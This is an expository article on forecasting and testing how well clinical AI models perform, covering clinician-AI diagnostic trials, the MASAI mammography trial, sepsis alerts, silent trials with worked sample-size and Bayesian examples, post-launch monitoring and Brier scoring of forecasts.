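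One way to compare these trials is by the share of the model's lead that physicians gained when they used it. In the 2024 trial, GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than physicians without it, and physicians who used it scored 2 points higher, or 11% of that lead. The table gives ranges for the 2026 trial because the paper reports the score of the AI alone as 87% in one place and 90% in another.

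| | Physicians alone | With the model | Model alone | Share of the lead captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Treatment and tests | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Diagnosis, 2026, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% | 67–83% |
| Diagnosis, 2026, clinician first | 75% | 82% | 87–90% | 47–58% |

Suppose a new model scores 88% alone and a hospital's physicians score 78% without it. If using the model closes 11% of that gap, the physicians will score about 79%, and if it closes 91%, they will score about 87%. Uncertainty about how they will use the model therefore accounts for a range of about 8 points in their predicted score, most of the 10-point gap.

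Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement since 2024 to the new way of working, because GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. But the clinicians also differed between the trials, with 39% using generative AI at least weekly in the later one, compared with 16% in the earlier one. The 75% also comes from the first answers of the clinicians who then saw the AI's analysis, so some of their gain may come from having a second look at the case.

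Using the model made some answers worse. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The AI was also less independent than the design intended, which limits how well it can correct a clinician's mistakes. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's own list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician answered first and in 3% when the AI did.

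There is little evidence on current models because the trials published in 2026 often tested old ones, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In September, MedPage Today (2026) reported a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. Physicians diagnosed written rheumatology cases about as accurately with it as without it, but faster. Whether a hospital could count that as a success depends on whether it wants to save time or reduce wrong diagnoses.

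Most randomised trials have used written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. In real care, clinicians may pay less attention to a model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but also that it had little effect on their decisions.

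### Predicting which clinicians will benefit

Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested expectations about who benefits most from AI, for example that junior clinicians do. In the study, 140 radiologists judged 324 cases for 15 conditions with and without AI predictions, giving each condition a probability from 0 to 100. The researchers defined error as the distance from the reference probability, and the gain from AI as the reduction in that error. For example, if the reference is 80 and a radiologist says 50 without AI and 65 with it, the error falls from 30 to 15, a gain of 15 points.

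The gains varied widely, and a radiologist's years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict them. The AI's errors mattered more, since wrong predictions made the radiologists less accurate. A hospital therefore can't assume that giving a model only to its junior staff will capture most of the benefit. A 2026 meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammograms, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, found no significant improvement from AI assistance for either junior or senior radiologists.

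Past scores can also mislead. Suppose two radiologists each have a true average error of 20 points, but on a small set of cases one happens to average 24 and the other 16. If AI reduces both errors to 18, the first radiologist appears to improve by 6 points and the second to get worse by 2, although AI has helped each by 2. Whoever was unlucky without AI will seem to benefit most. A hospital can avoid this by using one set of cases to identify its weaker readers and another to measure how much they gain.

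### The MASAI mammography trial

The strongest evidence that clinicians can use a model well comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two reading procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. The analysis excluded 19 of these women.

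In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a commercial AI system scored each one from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last screening. A procedure that saves work by missing cancers would produce more interval cancers.

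| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the trial's three analyses, reports that radiologists' reading workload was 44.2% lower with AI. Having only one radiologist read each mammogram would have halved the number of readings, so the saving was close to the most this procedure could achieve.

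MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the new procedure was acceptably close to the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept a relative increase of up to 20% in interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. About 82 women in the AI group had interval cancers, compared with 93 in the other group. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the trial established non-inferiority. Because the confidence interval includes increases of up to 18%, the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, despite AusDoc's headline.

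The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = 0.031), and we can see where it came from. If we count interval cancers as the ones that screening missed, sensitivity with AI is

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, an extra 1.4 per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the other extra cancers may have been caught years before they would have caused symptoms, which could save lives. Others might never have caused harm, so finding them would have led to unnecessary treatment. As Sánchez notes, MASAI did not measure this kind of overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

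The trial tested a procedure in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so its results don't show how accurate the AI would be alone. A clinic that let software clear some mammograms without a radiologist, as in Leibig and colleagues' simulation, would be using a different procedure. So would a country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, and the AI could not eliminate a second reading there. A forecaster can apply the Swedish results most confidently to a programme that currently uses two readers and would adopt the same procedure.

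AI has also raised detection rates in colonoscopy. Sánchez reports a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. But relying on AI may weaken doctors' own skills. In a before-and-after study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely, though such a study can't rule out other causes. If the decline is real, a later comparison would make AI look more helpful than it is, because doctors would have become worse at working without it.

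### Whether sepsis alerts help patients

In MASAI, the radiologists' reading led directly to a decision about whether to recall a woman. A sepsis alert, however, helps only if it arrives before doctors suspect sepsis, they act on it, and the earlier treatment improves the patient's outcome.

A hospital that doesn't buy a model will often have a simpler alert, such as one based on the SIRS count. The model's benefit is then the difference in outcomes between the two alerts. The invented figures below show what could happen to 1,000 patients with sepsis under each alert.

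| | Model's alert | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 700 | 600 |
| Flagged before doctors suspected sepsis | 200 | 180 |
| Treated earlier because of the alert | 100 | 90 |
| Deaths prevented, at 1 for every 25 treated earlier | 4 | 3.6 |

The model flags 100 more patients than the simple rule but prevents less than one extra death. If about 15% of patients with sepsis die, a trial would need roughly 12 million of them in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. A model can therefore be clearly more sensitive than a simple rule without measurably changing survival.

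Epic's first model, whose accuracy varied so much between hospitals, also appears to have had a serious problem with timing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. About 41% of the patients with sepsis had an alert at some point, but the model's sensitivity within a six-hour window was 14.7%. The median warning time was 0 minutes, so half of the alerts came no earlier than the onset of sepsis.

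ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports a more favourable result. Patients whose physicians received the model's alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. An alert can speed treatment even when a doctor already suspects sepsis, for example by reminding them to order the drugs, and an AUROC would not measure that benefit. The two findings are therefore compatible, though they also come from different hospitals.

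How clinicians respond is harder to study, because they choose which alerts to act on. The American Medical Association describes a study of another system, TREWS, in which patients got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians may still have confirmed alerts fastest for patients whose sepsis was most obvious, and they would have treated those patients quickly anyway. To measure the alert's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign whether clinicians could receive it and compare all the patients in both groups, including those whose alerts nobody confirmed.

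False alarms can also make clinicians less likely to act on alerts. Even Epic's more accurate second version produced so many false alarms that Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to find ways to silence some of them. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and clinicians act on half of those alerts, so 30% of patients with sepsis get a response. If the hospital lowers the cut-off to catch 80% of cases, but the extra false alarms lead clinicians to act on only a third of the alerts, then only 27% of patients with sepsis get a response.

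## Testing the forecast before relying on the model

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that looks for fractures on emergency department X-rays. Emergency doctors read these X-rays first, and a radiologist's report follows hours later. The hospital wants to know whether the model would clearly beat its emergency doctors, which it defines as finding at least 6 more of every 100 fractures with a specificity no more than 3 percentage points lower. The hospital and its numbers are made up for illustration.

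### From a starting probability to a forecast

The forecaster starts with a 36% chance that the model will clearly beat the doctors, which is within the range of clear-win rates in the earlier reviews (20% to 46%). The model's accuracy hardly changed when its maker tested it at three other hospitals, which is encouraging, but this hospital uses scanners that were not in the model's training data.

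By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the model will clearly beat the doctors by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the model clearly beats the doctors, divided by its probability if the model doesn't. Suppose 60% of models that clearly beat local doctors had stable results elsewhere, compared with 30% of other models. The ratio for stable results is then 2. If 28% of the successful models and 40% of the others faced unfamiliar scanners, the ratio for unfamiliar scanners is 0.7.

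The calculation is:

starting odds: 0.36 ÷ 0.64 = 0.5625

new odds: 0.5625 × 2 × 0.7 = 0.7875

new probability: 0.7875 ÷ 1.7875 = 44%

Both ratios are guesses, so it helps to see how much the answer depends on them.

| Ratio for stable results elsewhere (illustrative) | Scanner ratio 0.5 | Scanner ratio 0.7 | Scanner ratio 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30% | 37% | 43% |
| 2 | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| 3 | 46% | 54% | 60% |

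Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, both among models that clearly beat the doctors and among those that don't. They may not be independent here. If the three other hospitals all used familiar scanners, their stable results are weaker evidence about a hospital with unfamiliar ones. The forecaster should then re-estimate the ratio for those results, taking the new scanner into account. If it is 1.3 instead of 2, the forecast is 34%, slightly below the starting estimate.

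A forecast anywhere between 30% and 60% is a poor basis for buying or rejecting the model. The methods for estimating transfer loss from unlabelled X-rays could narrow this range, but a local test would reduce the uncertainty more.

### Designing the silent trial

A silent trial hides the model's output from clinicians and tests the whole system as well as the model's accuracy. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) point out in *STEP* that eligible cases may go unidentified and results may arrive too late to use. The hospital has to decide four things before the first X-ray.

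The trial should include every eligible X-ray in the period, including blurred images and limbs with metal plates. Collections of past cases often leave such images out, sometimes because of information that nobody had at the time. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside live patient records, notes that silent trials can expose this mistake. The mix of patients may also have changed since the past cases were collected. In the trial in *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 10.1% of the live X-rays came from patients who soon got worse, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data.

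Two radiologists set the reference answer for each X-ray by deciding whether it shows a fracture, using later scans and follow-up visits where these exist. They don't know what the model or the emergency doctor concluded. The emergency doctor has to record their own reading before the radiologist's report arrives, because the margin between the model and the doctor can't be measured without it.

The hospital keeps the model, its cut-off and the software that prepares the images unchanged throughout the test. If the supplier updates any of them partway through, the results before and after the update come from different versions.

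**Success criteria.** Duke's innovation institute sets targets relative to standard practice before it even builds a model, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*, and it counts workload, such as alerts per shift, as well as accuracy. The invented hospital chooses these criteria, all illustrative:

- The model finds significantly more fractures than the doctors, at the 5% level.
- Its specificity is at most 3 points lower than theirs.
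- It returns a result within 10 minutes for at least 98% of X-rays.
- Among children, and among patients with metal implants, it finds at most 10 percentage points fewer fractures than the doctors do.

The last criterion follows *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, which recommends subgroup checks during the silent stage and stress tests on images with severe metal artefacts.

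### How many patients the trial needs

Because this is a paired comparison, only the cases that one side alone gets right count. Let *a* be the share of cases in which only the model is right, and *b* the share in which only the doctor is right. The standard formula for the number of cases is

***n* = (1.96 × √(*a* + *b*) + 0.84 × √(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²))² ÷ (*a* − *b*)²**

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that a trial of this size would detect the difference 80% of the time if it really exists. If *a* is 12% and *b* is 6%, then

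*n* = (1.96 × 0.424 + 0.84 × 0.420)² ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 390

The number of cases needed depends on both the gap between the two sides and how often they disagree. With *a* at 22% and *b* at 16%, the gap is still 6 points, but the trial needs about 825 cases because the two sides disagree more often. If the total disagreement stays at 18% and the gap halves to 3 points, the trial needs nearly 1,570. A hospital rarely knows *a* and *b* in advance, so it may have to estimate them from a small pilot.

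Only X-rays with a fracture can be used to test the hospital's main criterion, so the hospital needs 390 patients with fractures. The rarer fractures are, the more patients it must include to find that many.

| Condition | Share of patients who have it | Patients needed to include 390 with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures at the invented hospital (illustrative) | 25% | 1,560 |
| Rib fractures at a Taipei emergency department | 2.8% | about 13,900 |
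| Cancers found by screening in London | 0.8% | about 49,000 |

The two real rates come from the silent trials described below. For the rarer conditions, a hospital can run the trial longer or pool its cases with those of other hospitals. It can also add stored X-rays with known fractures, but those don't test the model on patients as they arrive.

The size of the trial also affects what the forecaster should predict. There is a 44% chance that the model is clearly better, but a trial with 80% power will miss some real differences. If a model that isn't clearly better is exactly level with the doctors, it will still appear significantly better 2.5% of the time by luck. The chance that the trial finds the model significantly better is then

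0.44 × 0.80 + 0.56 × 0.025 = 37%

If it does, the probability that the model really is clearly better rises from 44% to 96%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 14%, so one disappointing trial of this size doesn't rule out a clearly better model. These figures leave out the other three criteria, and they are somewhat too neat because they also leave out the possibility that the model is only slightly better than the doctors.

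### A real silent trial of fracture detection

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the closest real parallel in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*. They used a model to detect broken ribs on 23,251 sets of X-rays at the emergency department of MacKay Memorial Hospital in Taipei between April and July 2023. The staff treating patients never saw its output.

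The model found 89.5% of fracture cases in stored images but 74.5% in live patients, where its specificity was 93.3%. Part of the drop may be due to an inflated score on the earlier test, because the team had split its stored data by image, and images of one patient could land on both sides of the split. According to the radiologists, only 24.2% of the patients the model flagged had a fracture. It raised about 19 alerts a day, of which about 5 were correct.

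The trial also uncovered a problem that no test on stored images could have revealed. An overloaded graphics processor stopped the model for 14 days, during which the department took 3,610 sets of X-rays. Huang and colleagues kept these in their accuracy figures, because the radiologists' reports still existed. But a doctor waiting for an alert would have received none. If fractures were spread evenly over the period, the share that would have triggered a live alert was

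74.5% × (1 − 3,610 ÷ 23,251) = 63%

This is why the invented hospital has a criterion for missing results.

The reference standard was the ordinary radiology report, which can miss fractures. The team picked 11 patients who had also had a CT scan and whom the model had flagged but the report had cleared. Seven had a fracture. Some of the 1,357 apparent false alarms were therefore correct, but we can't estimate how many from these 11, because the team chose cases that had a scan and seemed clinically relevant. No one searched in the same way for fractures that both the model and the report had missed. The trial also did not systematically score the emergency doctors, so it can't show whether the model would have outperformed them.

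Systems that read text can also score lower in live use. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. In a three-month silent trial on 884 notes in 2025, it performed worse than it had on past notes, and its severity grades matched those of human reviewers on 62% of notes. The researchers attributed the drop in performance to changes in the mix of patients and in how staff wrote notes.

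### Stop, recalibrate, restrict or proceed

A failed criterion doesn't by itself tell the hospital what to do. That depends on what went wrong.

The hospital should stop the trial and look for a fault if the model can no longer tell sick patients from healthy ones. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in its silent trial, where it flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger, and their obstructed kidneys were more often on the right, so the team first gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney. That raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the model had been trained on JPEG files and was now receiving PNG files. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about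 0.85.

The team had found that repair by experimenting on the trial's data, so the score of 0.85 could have been partly luck. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 202 new patients, in which it scored 0.91 to 0.92. The first trial may have kept a useless model from reaching clinicians. If the team hadn't then looked for the cause of the failure, they might have concluded that a good model didn't work on younger infants.

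Recalibration suits a model that still ranks patients well but has the wrong cut-off. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography model silently on 9,266 women at 12 London sites. Its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on older data. But it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had chosen the cut-offs using mammograms from 2016 and ran the trial in 2023.

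After about two weeks, they raised the cut-offs. The model's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service but only to 10% at the second, about twice the readers' rate. Checking a new cut-off on new patients is therefore essential. A higher cut-off can also miss more cancers, and the trial included only 73 cancers, too few to measure well how many more would be missed.

If a model works for only some patients, the hospital can restrict its use to them. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts from a microscope slide whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. On earlier cases, its AUROC was about 0.90 for samples from the original tumour and 0.76 for samples from places where the cancer had spread. The team limited the trial to original tumours and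 fixed the cut-offs beforehand. On 197 new samples, the AUROC was 0.89, almost exactly as expected.

The plan was to use the model only to decide which patients could skip a rapid genetic test. With the least cautious cut-offs, 43% of patients would have skipped it, and 96.3% of the negative results would have been correct, compared with 95.4% when the rapid test was used alone in the past. The trial had too few samples to establish that the new procedure is better, but it supports the claim that the procedure is about as good.

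A model that meets every criterion has still not helped a patient, because nobody has acted on its output. The next step is a randomised trial in which some clinicians see the output and others don't, as in MASAI. Running the model silently is useful in a trial too. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a language model that checked clinicians' decisions at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. The model also ran in the background for clinicians in the comparison group, without showing them anything, so the researchers could compare visits in which clinicians received an alert with visits in which they would have received one.

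### The invented hospital's result

The silent trial at the invented hospital ends after 1,560 X-rays. The results, all illustrative, are as follows.

| | 390 X-rays with a fracture | 1,170 X-rays without one |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 340 (87%) | 1,030 (88%) |
| Doctor right | 312 (80%) | 1,111 (95%) |
| Only the model right | 50 | 24 |
| Only the doctor right | 22 | 105 |

The model found 7 more of every 100 fractures than the doctors did, and a split of 50 to 22 would be very unlikely if the two were equally good. But the model failed the hospital's written criteria because its specificity was 7 points lower than the doctors', and the limit was 3 points.

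Of the 140 false alarms, 90 came from one new scanner that had taken a fifth of the images. The model wrongly flagged 38% of the fracture-free X-rays from that scanner, compared with 5% from the others. The hospital could leave that scanner out or set a separate cut-off for it. But it would be choosing either rule after seeing the results, and some division of the data will always look good if enough are tried. It should therefore settle on the new rule and then run the model silently on new patients before planning a randomised trial.

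### Guidance on staged evaluation

This sequence is close to what recent guidance recommends. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists six stages:

1. Development on past cases
2. External validation in other places and periods
3. A silent trial
4. A small study of how clinicians use the model
5. A randomised trial
6. Monitoring after launch

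The silent stage has no settled standards yet. An international group called CANAIRI is developing them, according to the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*.

NICE, which advises the health service in England, allows some of these stages to overlap for fracture software. It permits urgent care centres to use four products (BoneView, RBfracture, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert) for two years while the companies gather evidence. It limits a fifth, qMSK, to research. The missing evidence includes clinicians' accuracy with and without the software, how often the software fails and why, and how well it works in different groups of patients. NICE last reviewed the guidance in January 2025.

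NICE considers the risk low because a clinician still makes the decision and a radiologist still checks the X-ray. That reasoning would not apply to a hospital that let the model clear patients by itself. NICE also suggests that clinicians read the X-ray before they see the model's answer, to protect their skills.

Few products go through all the stages. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* reviewed 40 studies of fracture models. Eleven used outside data, and one tested its model on new patients. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only 3 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States. Hospitals should therefore expect to do much of the testing themselves, but many lack the means. In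 TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*, 44% of 27 American health leaders said they had a dedicated environment for testing such tools.

### Monitoring after launch

The quickest warning signs can be measured without knowing the correct diagnoses. A hospital can track each day how many X-rays got no result, how many the model flagged, and which scanner took them. In London, the recall rate revealed the problem within two weeks, long before the researchers could have known about cancers that the model had missed. But a change in the alert rate doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate, since a week of icy pavements would also raise it by causing more fractures.

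Someone has to check the model's answers to measure its accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is normally right on 90% of X-rays. Radiologists check 100 random ones each month and raise an alarm if they find 16 or more errors. If accuracy falls to 80%, they have an 87% chance of raising the alarm in the first month. If it falls only to 85%, the chance is 43%. Even when accuracy hasn't changed, there is a 4% chance of a false alarm each month, and a 39% chance of at least one over a year. After a single alarm, it therefore makes sense to check more cases before switching the model off.

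Once doctors can see the model's answers, their readings no longer show how well they would do alone. The hospital can keep measuring the margin between the doctors and the model if doctors record a first reading before the answer appears, which NICE suggests for a different reason.

Some changes, such as new equipment or a new group of patients, call for a new silent test even if no alarm has gone off. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports a problem that Kelly and colleagues also saw in their older data, where the model recalled 10.9% of women on a newer scanner and 6.3% on an older one from the same manufacturer. The patient group could change if, for example, a nearby children's hospital closes and its patients come to this emergency department.

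The model may also change. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of a commercial mammography model, Transpara, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The old version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the 737 cancers found by screening, and the new version to 93.5%. Of these cancers, 58 gained the highest score and 11 lost it. Among 200 cancers diagnosed between screenings, 23 gained it and 24 lost it. The new version also gave the highest score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled and found healthy, up from 25.2%. A hospital that acts on the highest score would get all of these changes at once, but it can measure them beforehand by running the new version alongside the old one without acting on the new scores. The sample-size formula for comparing a model with a doctor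 also works for comparing two versions.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that American rules let a manufacturer get a plan for future changes authorised in advance and then make those changes without a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. Most manufacturers have not used such plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Hospitals should still have a contract that requires notice of every update and lets them keep the old version until they have tested the new one.

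Setting the rules for updates in advance makes it harder to approve a version just because someone wants it. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* (2026) describes AEGIS, a framework from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. It assigns each new version one of four outcomes: approval, conditional approval, referral for clinical review or rejection. A separate alarm covers the version already in use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence on how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice.

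### Scoring the forecasts

The invented hospital can also learn from the forecast itself. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, works equally well for people's predictions about models and models' predictions about patients. The hospital can only score what it can observe, which here is the trial's verdict. The forecaster gave a 37% chance of success and the model failed, so the score is 0.37² = 0.14. Had the model passed, the score would have been 0.63² = 0.40. The hospital should write down the exact event along with the probability, so that it isn't tempted to count the trial as a success because the model did well on the other scanners.

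One score is almost no evidence of how good a forecaster is, but a collection of scores can be informative. As an illustration, suppose the hospital has made 20 forecasts over several years.

| Forecast | Number of models | Models that succeeded | Total of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 2.10 |
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 2.80 |
| All | 20 | 9 | 4.90 |

The Brier score is 4.90 ÷ 20 = 0.245. Nine of the 20 models succeeded, and someone who had said 45% every time would have scored 0.2475. By that standard the forecasts were nearly worthless, but the score can be split into parts that show why:

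0.2475 − 0.0225 + 0.0200 = 0.245

Telling promising models from unpromising ones improved the forecasters' score by 0.0225, since 60% of one group succeeded and 30% of the other. Poor calibration worsened it by 0.0200, all because they forecast 80% for the ten models that succeeded 60% of the time. If they had forecast 60% for those models, they would have scored 0.225. They sorted the models well but were too confident about the better ones, which is easier to correct than being well calibrated but poor at sorting.

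With so few forecasts, even this could be chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten forecasts of 80% will see six or fewer successes about 12% of the time. Hospitals can learn faster by pooling their records or by forecasting several results for each trial, such as the transfer loss and the share of X-rays without a result. But forecasts about the same trial tend to be right or wrong together, so five of them provide less evidence than one forecast from each of five separate trials.

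The same record can replace some of the guesses in the forecast. Suppose the scanners were unfamiliar for 3 of the 9 models that succeeded and 6 of the 11 that failed. The likelihood ratio for unfamiliar scanners is then 33% ÷ 55%, or about 0.6, close to the 0.7 the forecaster assumed.

If the hospital tests only the models that are forecast to succeed, it never finds out how many of the rejected ones would have succeeded too, so it can't tell whether the forecaster is too pessimistic. It could estimate this by silently running a few of the rejected models, chosen at random, without exposing any patient to their advice.
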